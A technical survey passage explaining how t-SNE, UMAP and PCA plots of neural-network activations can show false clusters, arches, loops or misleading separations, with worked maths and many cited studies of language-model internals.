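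t-SNE can miss clusters without any interference as well. Yang and colleagues collected five large datasets, from 58,000 sensor readings on a space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. For each, they computed the affinities or the neighbour graph and sorted the points by cluster, using labels assigned by hand. Most of the strong affinities fell inside clusters, so the information t-SNE needed was present in its input. They ran t-SNE for 10,000 iterations, ten times the default. Three of the pictures looked like a diamond filled with many tiny groups, one looked like a ball, and the last like a tangle of hair. None showed the major clusters.

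Yang and colleagues tried to repair the pictures for the three smallest datasets. Varying the perplexity between 10 and 150 did not help, and neither did changing how heavy a tail t-SNE uses for affinities on the page. A better optimiser found layouts with lower loss on all three, but these showed the clusters no more clearly. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, produced layouts that showed the clusters clearly. These layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than the t-SNE layouts that hid the clusters, so longer or better optimisation of that loss cannot be expected to help on these datasets.

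The likely cause is the same as for the false tears. A perplexity of 30, or even 150, connects each point to only a tiny part of a cluster with tens of thousands of members. On the shuttle data, at a perplexity of 30, 90% of the pairs within a cluster had less than a tenth of the affinity that an even split would give them, and at a perplexity of 500, 51% still did. When distant parts of a cluster attract each other so weakly, repulsion can break the cluster into fragments that fill the page. Much larger perplexities did not solve the problem, because they blurred the boundaries between clusters until a single clump remained.

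The case is incomplete because whether the data is well clustered depends partly on labels that people chose, and Yang and colleagues do not report trying more informative starting layouts, which can keep the parts of a cluster together. Five counterexamples also don't show how often t-SNE fails on activations, where its plots have often recovered known classes. But they do show that a plot without separate islands is poor evidence that the data has no clusters, particularly when the plot contains tens of thousands of activations and the perplexity was left at its default.

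## Why does PCA draw curves and loops from random or merely smooth data?

PCA's typical artefact is a smooth curve. PCA has no step that pulls neighbours together, so it does not create the compact false clusters that t-SNE and UMAP can. Many sets of points taken from neural networks have an order, such as training steps, layers or positions in a text. If points close together in that order are similar, PCA tends to arrange the whole set along an arch, a wave or a loop. The order can be real even when the bends and crossings mean nothing. The same shapes also appear when every step of the sequence is random.

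These curves puzzled researchers who used PCA to plot training runs, where each point was a copy of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at intervals. A mathematics blog post, *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, recounts that an early study found strange oscillations and Lissajous curves, the figures drawn by a point that swings at one rate horizontally and another vertically. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that PCA of a random walk produces the same figures.

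### The components of a random walk

A random walk adds an independent random step to its position each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, n$$

The steps $\xi_t$ have mean zero, and we can scale them so that their average squared length is 1. The result requires the steps to spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Independent random vectors spread this widely are nearly perpendicular, so the $n$ steps behave like $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length.

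PCA usually starts from the covariance matrix, but it can also start from the $n \times n$ matrix of dot products between the centred points. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor. Each eigenvector of the dot-product matrix lists the coordinates of all $n$ points on one component, up to scale. For the random walk this matrix is

$$K = C\,(S^\top S)^{-1}\,C$$

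where $S$ turns positions into steps by subtracting each position from the next one, and $C$ subtracts the mean. Apart from the ends of the sequence, multiplying a list of numbers $u_t$ by $S^\top S$ gives

$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}$$

This is the discrete version of a second derivative, with the sign reversed. The second derivative of a cosine is a multiple of the same cosine, and the discrete version has the same property. If $u_t = \cos(\pi k t/n)$, the result is $2[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]\,u_t$, or about $(\pi k/n)^2 u_t$ when $k$ is small compared with $n$. Since $K$ contains the inverse of $S^\top S$, its eigenvalues are about

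$$\lambda_k \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the eigenvalues add up to $n^2/6$, and component $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j} = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, so a plot of the first two shows 76%, even though the walk spreads its steps evenly over thousands of dimensions. For ordered data, a high explained variance is not evidence that the process behind the points is simple.

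The coordinate of point $t$ on component $k$ is proportional to $\frac{1}{k}\cos(\pi kt/n)$. Along the first component the walk moves once from one side to the other, and along the second it goes across and comes back. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve, and plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop.

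Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Its coordinates on the first five components usually differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. With 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but kept their shapes, even when the steps varied more in some directions than in others. They also derived the same curves for a walk with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

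The path bends because its steps are perpendicular. The squared lengths of perpendicular steps add, so if each step is one unit long, the squared distance between two points equals the number of steps between them. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the start and the end are each $\sqrt{500}\approx22.4$ units from the halfway point and $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$ units from each other. These three points form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the halfway point.

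Any three points taken in order along the walk also form a right-angled triangle, so nothing special happens halfway. But the parabola has its tip there, which a viewer could easily mistake for a change of phase in the process. If someone ran PCA on only the first 500 steps, the tip would move to step 250.

### How closely training resembles a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this prediction with two real training runs. One was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The other was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the parameters at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and at every hundredth step throughout. They projected the ResNet's parameters onto 30,000 random directions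 before running PCA, because the full set had too many dimensions.

The variances of the ResNet's principal components were close to those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially late in training. Its curves from the middle of training looked almost the same as the simulated ones. The linear model started out moving in a more consistent direction than a random walk. By the middle of training, it behaved more like an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk pulled towards a fixed point, more strongly the farther away it gets.

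The ResNet's large first component suggests drift, a small average movement in one direction that is hard to see over a few steps because the random movement is larger. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with the square root of that number, so even a weak drift soon matters. If each step has length 1 and includes a drift of $\mu$, the drift contributes $n^3\mu^2/12$ to the total variation over $n$ steps and the random part contributes $n^2/6$. The two are equal when $\mu = \sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.045 for 1,000 steps.

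The arch remains even with strong drift. The first component then changes almost linearly with time, but the second still moves in one direction and then back, so the ends of the arch flare outwards. The ResNet's pictures had this flare.

The comparison shows that a PCA picture hardly distinguishes training from a random walk, so an arch in a picture of training is no evidence about the shape of the problem the optimiser is solving. Training is still not random, since the ResNet ended with 71% accuracy on held-out images, which no random walk through its parameters would achieve.

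*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers saved at many points in training, and cautions in its appendix that turning points on the first few components should be interpreted carefully. It treats one such trend as meaningful only because the trend agrees with the models' loss on inputs unlike the training data, which is measured without PCA.

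### Arches from order alone

PCA can also draw an arch from data with no randomness. Suppose the points have an order, and the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are in that order, falling as the separation grows. The matrix of dot products then has nearly the same value along each diagonal, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are approximately waves. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two components usually trace an arch. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect.

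Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analyzed 669 votes of the United States House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance $d$ between two members roughly as the share of votes on which the two disagreed, then converted it to $1-e^{-d}$, which keeps small distances almost unchanged and compresses large ones. They plotted the members with classical multidimensional scaling, which, as de Bodt and colleagues note, is equivalent to PCA when its input is ordinary Euclidean distance. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

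To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues modelled the members as evenly spaced points on a line from left to right. Classical scaling would return the line if given the exact distances, but the compressed distances don't fit on a line. If the two ends are 1 apart, each is 0.5 from the middle, and the compressed distances are 0.63 and 0.39. A straight line would need the ends to be $0.39+0.39=0.78$ apart, so the points have to lie on a curve.

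PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture, and the same model explains why. In the model, every bill has a cut-point on the line, and members on opposite sides of it vote in opposite ways. Two members therefore disagree only on the bills whose cut-points lie between them. The squared Euclidean distance between their voting records is the number of those bills, which is proportional to the members' distance on the line. In a random walk, the squared distance between two positions is likewise proportional to the number of steps between them, so PCA draws the same arch for both.

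The second component then separates moderates from members at both extremes. The model has only one political dimension, but a reader might name this component "extremism" and count it as a second. The order along an arch can therefore be correct while the second axis adds no new information. A reader could make the same mistake with activations ordered by how positive a text is, because the second component would separate neutral texts from strongly worded ones whether or not the network represents strength of feeling separately.

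Population genetics provides an example of such a misreading. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts how Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to human genes across Europe and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient population expansions. Novembre and Stephens later showed that similar gradients arise without any expansion if people resemble their neighbours more than distant populations. In simulations of farmers spreading across Europe, the gradient often ran at right angles to the direction of the spread. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem of periodic shapes and proposes a version of PCA that models the similarity between neighbours and removes its effect.

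### Phantom oscillations

In neuroscience, Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) traced wave-shaped components to smoothness and to shifts in time. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording point out that almost everything in the world changes gradually over time or space. PCA will therefore often find waves in signals that contain no oscillation, and two waves plotted against each other often make a shape that looks meaningful.

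Shifts work differently. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, multiplied by its own constant $a_i$. The whole population then varies along a single direction, and one component describes it completely. If neuron $i$ responds slightly early or late, by $\tau_i$, its activity becomes

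$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

The term $z'(t)$, the rate of change of the signal, acts as a second signal with its own direction, and larger shifts add further terms. A bell curve rises and then falls, so $z'$ is positive and then negative, like one cycle of an oscillation. Plotting $z'$ against $z$ gives a closed loop that starts and ends at rest. The loop looks like rotation, although the neurons only share a single rise and fall.

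The units of a language model could produce the same loop if they all responded to one event in a text, such as the end of a quotation, but some responded a token or two later than others. The delays would be real, but the network would not be repeating a cycle.

### Open and closed sequences

PCA can draw a circle when the data follow an order without ends, such as the months of the year, rather than an order with two ends. Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, analysed data on a grid whose edges join up and whose statistics are the same at every position. The principal components are then waves that fit a whole number of times around the grid. For points on a ring, each such wave comes as a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues. If the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, the first two components are $\cos(2\pi t/n)$ and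 $\sin(2\pi t/n)$, which together draw a circle. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) produced sine and cosine components from a single random list of numbers that contained no wave, by making 1,000 copies of the list and rotating each by a random amount.

A clean circle may describe only a small part of the data. Suppose a network's activations for the twelve months all have length 1, with a dot product of 0.5 between neighbouring months (including December and January) and 0 between all other pairs. The matrix of dot products has eigenvalues $1+\cos(2\pi k/12)$ for $k = 0, \dots, 11$. Centring removes the $k = 0$ eigenvalue, and the two largest that remain are 1.87 each, out of a total of 10. PCA therefore draws a perfect circle that explains 37% of the variance. On the circle, January is near March and opposite July, but in the activations it is exactly as far from March as from July.

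Removing the link between December and January makes the year an open sequence. The first two components then explain 36% of the variance, and plotting them gives a horseshoe whose ends curl inwards until they nearly meet. The gap between December and January is only about 1.3 times as wide as the widest gap between neighbouring months. With a little noise, most viewers would also call this a circle.

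PCA draws an open sequence as a wide arch, easy to tell from a circle, when the similarity between positions falls off slowly, as in a random walk. If similarity falls off within a few positions, open and circular sequences look alike in the plot, and it is safer to check whether the ends are close together in the original space. Even a real circle doesn't show that the network computes with it.

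### Paths across the layers of a network

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a running sum. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation it received:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell$$

Researchers call this sum the residual stream. A token's activations after successive layers form a path, and many studies draw such paths with PCA. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) draws them for three small language models. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses larger collections of paths, pooling the activations of many prompts at all layers for each of three instruction-tuned models. It reports smooth curves ordered by depth and presents this "layer-aligned geometric trajectory" as a discovery about the residual stream.

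PCA would also draw a smooth curve ordered by depth if the updates were unrelated to one another. If the updates are perpendicular and equal in length, the random-walk formula holds, and the cosines are exact for any number of layers. With 32 layers, the first two components would explain 61% and 15% of the variance. All 32 updates can easily be perpendicular in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

A curve can be an artifact even if many prompts follow it. All prompts pass through the same weights, so their updates at each layer share an average component. If these averages are roughly perpendicular from layer to layer, every prompt will trace roughly the same arch.

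*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) measured properties relevant to both conditions. The equal-length condition does not hold in language models, because the distance between successive activations grows exponentially with depth, but in ResNets that distance stays roughly constant.

The language models' updates share some direction, but their paths are far from straight. The study rescales every update to length 1, then divides the number of updates by the distance from start to finish to get a line-shape score. A straight path scores 1, and a path of $L$ perpendicular updates scores $\sqrt{L}$, or about 5.7 for 32 layers. The language models averaged 4.24, and training made their paths straighter.

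When the steps of a random walk vary in size, its PCA plot is still curved, but the shape changes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially, and its curves resembled those of a complete training run, with long tails where the steps were large. PCA gives the same picture if the order of the points is reversed, so a walk with growing steps would have its long tail at the end. If a language model's updates grow with depth, its early layers would therefore sit close together and its late layers would spread out along a tail.

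A better comparison is therefore a random walk with the path's own step lengths. Studies that make this comparison for layers are hard to find, but *Progressive Cramming* (2026) makes it for a related kind of path, the one a vector follows as researchers compress text into it for a language model to reproduce. For each path, the study shuffled the step lengths, gave each step a random direction and added the steps up. It then counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

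| Model | Components for the real path | Components for the matched random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 360 million parameters | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the small models, the paths appear low-dimensional mostly because each one is a running sum of steps. The path in Llama-3.1-8B needs more components than the random walk, perhaps because some jumps partly undo earlier ones. All three paths would have looked low-dimensional without the random walk for comparison.

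Changing the activations can also distinguish a transformer from a random walk. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to other points in the PCA plane and let the remaining layers run. After a change at layer 0, the path often ended far from its usual course. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, it returned to that course more reliably. In a random walk, later steps don't depend on the current position, so the displacement would persist in full to the last layer. A return towards the usual path is therefore evidence that the updates depend on the activation, whereas a curve in a PCA picture is not.

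Researchers can also use PCA plots only for display and take their measurements in the original space. *Representations in Motion* (2026), for example, plots activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PCA but computes its angles and its measure of rotation using all the original dimensions.

### Components made of noise

When there are too few points, PCA can also find misleading components in data that have no order at all. If the data are pure noise, with uncorrelated dimensions that each have variance 1, the true variance is 1 in every direction, so there is no true first component. But with thousands of dimensions, PCA finds a direction in which the sample happens to vary far more than average.

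The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the result. For $n$ samples of unit-variance noise in $d$ dimensions, the non-zero eigenvalues lie approximately between

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

With 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 2.02 and the largest eigenvalue is about $3.02^2 \approx 9.1$, so the variance along the first component appears to be nine times its true value. The other nonzero eigenvalues decline smoothly to about 1.05. The remaining 3,097 are exactly zero, because 1,000 centred points span only 999 dimensions. PCA sorts the eigenvalues, so a plot of them slopes downwards and can look like a few strong components followed by many weak ones.

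More samples reduce the effect, but slowly:

| Samples in 4,096 dimensions | Largest eigenvalue of pure noise |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 |

When plotted, such noise forms a round cloud without clusters, so the picture itself is unlikely to mislead. But a researcher who reads the texts at the two ends of a component to name what separates them will usually find some theme, through the same pareidolia that makes people see shapes in random dots.

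Noise also distorts real components. With 1,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions, a single real direction stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds $1+\sqrt{d/n}$, or about 3.0. A direction with a true variance of 5 stands out, with an eigenvalue of about 10, but the component that PCA reports points about 53 degrees away from it. We can then be much more confident that the component exists than that its direction is right, so a name based on the direction could be wrong.

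### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis tests whether a component explains more variance than noise would. The researcher runs PCA on the activations and records the eigenvalues, then shuffles each dimension separately across the samples, so that the first number in an activation may come from one text and the second from another. This null model keeps each dimension's values, including any unusually large variance, but destroys the relations between dimensions. The researcher runs PCA on the shuffled data, repeats both steps many times, and keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank.

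*Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of a simulated network of neurons, used a permutation test of this type with 10,000 repetitions. The p-value for a component was the fraction of repetitions in which the permuted data gave a larger explained variance than the real data.

Parallel analysis assumes that the samples are independent, so it is unsuitable for the curves in the earlier examples. In a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first component explains 61% of the variance. Shuffling each dimension destroys both the order of the steps and the relations between dimensions, and the first component then explains less than 1%. The walk's first component, and many after it, would therefore pass the test as far beyond chance.

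*Asymptotic theory of principal component analysis for time series data* (Zhang and Tong, 2022) warns against applying theory for independent samples to sequential data. In economics, *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) examines the false relationships that appear in the eigenvalues when series change only gradually.

This problem also affects ordinary collections of activations, because successive tokens of a text often have similar activations. A sample of 1,000 tokens from ten texts therefore contains much less independent information than 1,000 tokens from 1,000 texts. Taking one token from each text restores approximate independence. If the study is about the order itself, the null model has to keep the smoothness and remove only the pattern being tested. For a path, a random walk with matched step lengths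 does this.

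## When does a faithful picture still mislead about what the network represents?

A null model can rule out chance, but a pattern that exists in the activations may still have a different cause from the one stated in the caption. Two groups of prompts may lie apart because one group's prompts are longer or use a different template, or because the inputs already differed before reaching the network. A single dimension with very large values can also determine the whole layout.

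### A few very large dimensions

PCA ranks directions by variance, so a dimension with large values counts for more than one with small values, whether or not it matters more to the network. Suppose activations have 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 with a standard deviation of 1. The large dimension's share of the variance is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+4{,}095\times1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{14{,}095}\approx71\%$$

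The first component is then almost exactly that dimension, and the horizontal axis of the picture plots one number out of 4,096.

t-SNE and UMAP usually choose neighbours by Euclidean distance, so they have the same problem. In the example, the 4,095 small dimensions add about 8,190 to the squared distance between two points, give or take 181. If the points also differ by 30 on the large dimension, less than a third of its standard deviation, that adds another 900. A point's nearest neighbours will therefore mostly be points with a similar value on the large dimension.

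Some language models have much larger values than this. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a value of 17,536 in one coordinate of the small model Pythia-410M, at the first token of a text. If this value occurs at one token in 512, it adds about 600,000 to the variance of its dimension. In a version of the model with a gate on the output of its attention layers, the largest value was 378.

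Dimensions with large values also inflate cosine similarity. Two vectors that share a value of 100 in one dimension and have unrelated values of about 1 in the other 4,095 have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared how Gemma-3 models represent negation in different languages. Dimensions with very large values made the languages look much more alike, so the study set those dimensions to zero before computing similarities.

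The size of the problem depends on the model. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured how evenly variance is spread across directions in eight models and found it much more concentrated in Qwen-3B than in Mistral-7B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) linked such concentration to very large activation values. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, and in models like it, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. Activations in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40, and models like it needed hundreds of components.

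*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a dimension in the final layer of XLNet, an older language model, that averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero. In two of the model's late layers, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset, so such an offset doesn't affect ordinary PCA. But if a dimension is huge at a few tokens and small elsewhere, its variance is large and subtracting the mean barely reduces its influence.

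A common remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the worked example, this reduces the large dimension's share of the variance from 71% to 0.02%. But it also gives dimensions that are almost all noise the same weight as the rest. Another remedy is to delete the large dimensions, but this can discard something the network uses. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied last-layer dimensions that take extreme values for most inputs and found that they help models predict frequent words. If clusters appear only after one of these treatments, the caption should mention that.

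### The first token and the position of the rest

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the most extreme values tend to occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. These values are also nearly constant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, after a particular layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. A picture that includes first tokens can therefore show a tight, distant cluster that contains almost no information about the texts.

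One such token can determine the first component. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on its effect. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's activation divided by the total squared length of all the others, and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. The strongest direction then holds at least

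$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

of the total squared length. If the first token has length 100 and is followed by 1,000 tokens of length 1, then $c=10$ and the share is at least 91%, whatever the other tokens represent. The bound applies to data without the mean subtracted, but subtracting it would change little, because one token in 1,001 hardly moves the mean.

One test of the cause was to remove one early layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The entropy of how squared length is spread over directions is near zero when one direction holds almost all of it. With the contribution removed, this entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. *Model Internal Sleuthing* may have found no very large values in this model because of which tokens it sampled.

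Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, had to deal with the first token when they plotted activations from GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA, all from books published before 1919. They recorded activations at six points in every block. Each block has an attention component that moves information between tokens and an MLP that processes each token separately. They report using GPT-2 Large but count 12 blocks, which fits the smallest GPT-2, so it is unclear which version they plotted.

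In the middle layers of both models, the first token's activation was far longer than the rest. Almost any token in the vocabulary produced a very long activation when it came first, so the special marker that opens LLaMA's texts was not the cause. Ning and colleagues therefore left the first token out of many of their pictures.

They also ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place. The first axis then follows the direction along which the activations have the largest average squared projection rather than the largest variance. If all activations have length 1 and their mean has length 0.8, the mean accounts for $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the total squared length. The first axis then mostly shows what the activations have in common, and its share of the squared length is not explained variance.

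For many pictures, every activation was scaled to length 1, because the longer activations of later layers would otherwise hide everything else. This discards any information in the length. It can also bend a straight line that misses the origin into an arc of a circle.

The resulting pictures showed an orderly progression through the layers of both models. For GPT-2, they also showed a wavy curve ordered by token position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, and earlier work had found that these vectors form a helix. The curve is therefore real, but it reflects a signal that GPT-2 adds to every text regardless of content. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) shows the same effect in a tiny network, where each token appears as eight separate points, one per position.

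LLaMA encodes position inside its attention components. The picture of its activations had a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether this shape came from the position encoding or from activations becoming more alike as the preceding text grows longer.

The position pictures also make position look more important than it is in any single activation. Each GPT-2 dot is an average over 128 passages (and several layers). Averaging preserves the effect of position but divides the variance from the passages' content by about 128.

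Ning and colleagues' main finding was that attention components and MLPs produce outputs in separate regions. The separation appeared in the PCA and UMAP pictures of both models and in every repeat of UMAP, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one layout. But they did not plot an untrained network, so the pictures don't show whether the separation comes from training or from the architecture alone.

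In some runs, UMAP also placed a few LLaMA activations so far from the others that the others were squeezed together. Two of these outliers, one from a full stop and one from a vertical bar, almost overlapped in the plot but had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

The choice of token can also change what a cluster means. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, but for the same prompts, activations at the last token of the template text after the instruction clustered by whether the model refused. Models refuse most harmful requests, so the two pictures can look alike, and it is easy to label the clusters with the wrong property.

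### Wording that separates the classes

Researchers often take the two classes they want to compare from different datasets, which also differ in vocabulary, length and format. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the classes in the activations.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined the claim that language models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes can separate benchmark questions from user chats, but benchmark questions also have a recognizable layout, such as a list of answer options. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and chats of similar length. A second probe's training data also included test items in chat form and user requests that another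 model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in chat form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark form | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the format. The second appears to detect tests whatever their format, but it may have learned to detect the sources instead, because all the chat-form test items came from one dialogue dataset and one model had rewritten all the requests.

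Wording can also explain the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to distinguish the two, with at least 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with harmless words while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers labelled most of these new prompts harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to change their structure, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. In PCA pictures of three models' activations, the harmless versions that kept the original structure clustered with the harmful originals.

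The models may still represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. But these were the original prompts, so the models could have relied on their wording.

A difference in harm could also lie along directions that the PCA picture leaves out. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a probe could tell apart activations linked to two datasets that a model had learned at different times, yet the two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components. Plotting activations along a direction fitted to the labels would reveal such a difference, but with thousands of dimensions, a fitted direction can separate random labels too.

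Some separation between harmful and harmless prompts remains when their wording is more closely matched. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used pairs of prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Probes on four base models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On a second set of prompts, their lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The probes therefore detected something beyond individual words, but part of what they detected was still the appearance of harm.

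*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) used probes to distinguish instructions from text that a model should treat only as data, and found that the separation barely depended on format. The probes scored about 0.92 in two models even when the study reversed the link between role and format after training. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51, close to chance.

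Even when prompts are matched for length, the classes can still differ in their words. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that in one set of 400 prompts, length alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.595, while how often each word appeared predicted it with an AUC of 0.993. A word-count classifier is quick to train, and if it separates the classes almost perfectly, a gap between them in a picture is weak evidence that the network represents anything more abstract than word choice.

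The separation between true and false statements also depends on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the classifiers' AUC on a set of simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became harder for the model to predict. The researchers trained new classifiers on each altered set, so poor transfer can't explain the drop. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even control templates, which did not ask the model to judge truth, changed the direction separating true from false statements in most layers.

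The mix of prompts also affects what PCA shows. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the sample and its mean lies a distance $\delta$ from the mean of the rest, the gap adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. For the same $\delta$, a group that makes up half the sample adds about 25 times as much variance as one that makes up 1%. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), PCA separated prompts containing a trigger phrase from the others when the sample included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only 10.

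Duplicates increase a group's share in the same way. They can also form islands in UMAP. If a prompt appears 20 times and UMAP uses 15 neighbours, every one of a copy's nearest neighbours is another copy.

### Structure that was there before training

Inputs that already form clusters tend to stay clustered in a network with random weights. Suppose an untrained layer computes $Wx$, where $W$ has $m$ rows of independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance $1/m$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

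$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx-Wy\rVert^2=\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

The squared distance typically differs from this average by a fraction $\sqrt{2/m}$, or about 2% when $m$ is 4,096, so the layer keeps the input's clusters almost exactly. The nonlinear step that follows changes the distances, but similar inputs usually stay closer together than dissimilar ones. This helps explain why Rauber and colleagues' untrained network separated handwritten digits almost as well as the raw pixels did.

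The way researchers prepare the inputs can also create clusters. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) gave a language model fixed token embeddings made from images of the characters. In a t-SNE picture, these embeddings formed prominent clusters that matched token length. All the images were the same size, so longer tokens produced denser images.

Training doesn't always erase structure that comes from the inputs. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), small networks learned to sort four input clusters into two classes. Both ReLU and tanh networks learned the task, but those with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, largely kept the geometry of the input clusters, while those with tanh moved closer to that of the two classes.

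Initial weights also affect the geometry. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compared networks with small and large initial weights. In the networks with large initial weights, the geometry stayed close to its random starting point even after training.

Inherited structure can also fade. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) examined a clothing-image classifier that had a single label for two kinds of bag. Training did not reward the network for telling them apart, and the distinction weakened or disappeared in the t-SNE pictures.

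To find out what training contributed, a researcher can run the same inputs through a randomly initialized network of the same architecture, with the same preprocessing and projection. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) states that if an untrained network gives a similar visualization, the visualization helps explain the architecture rather than the training. The visualization may also reflect the inputs.

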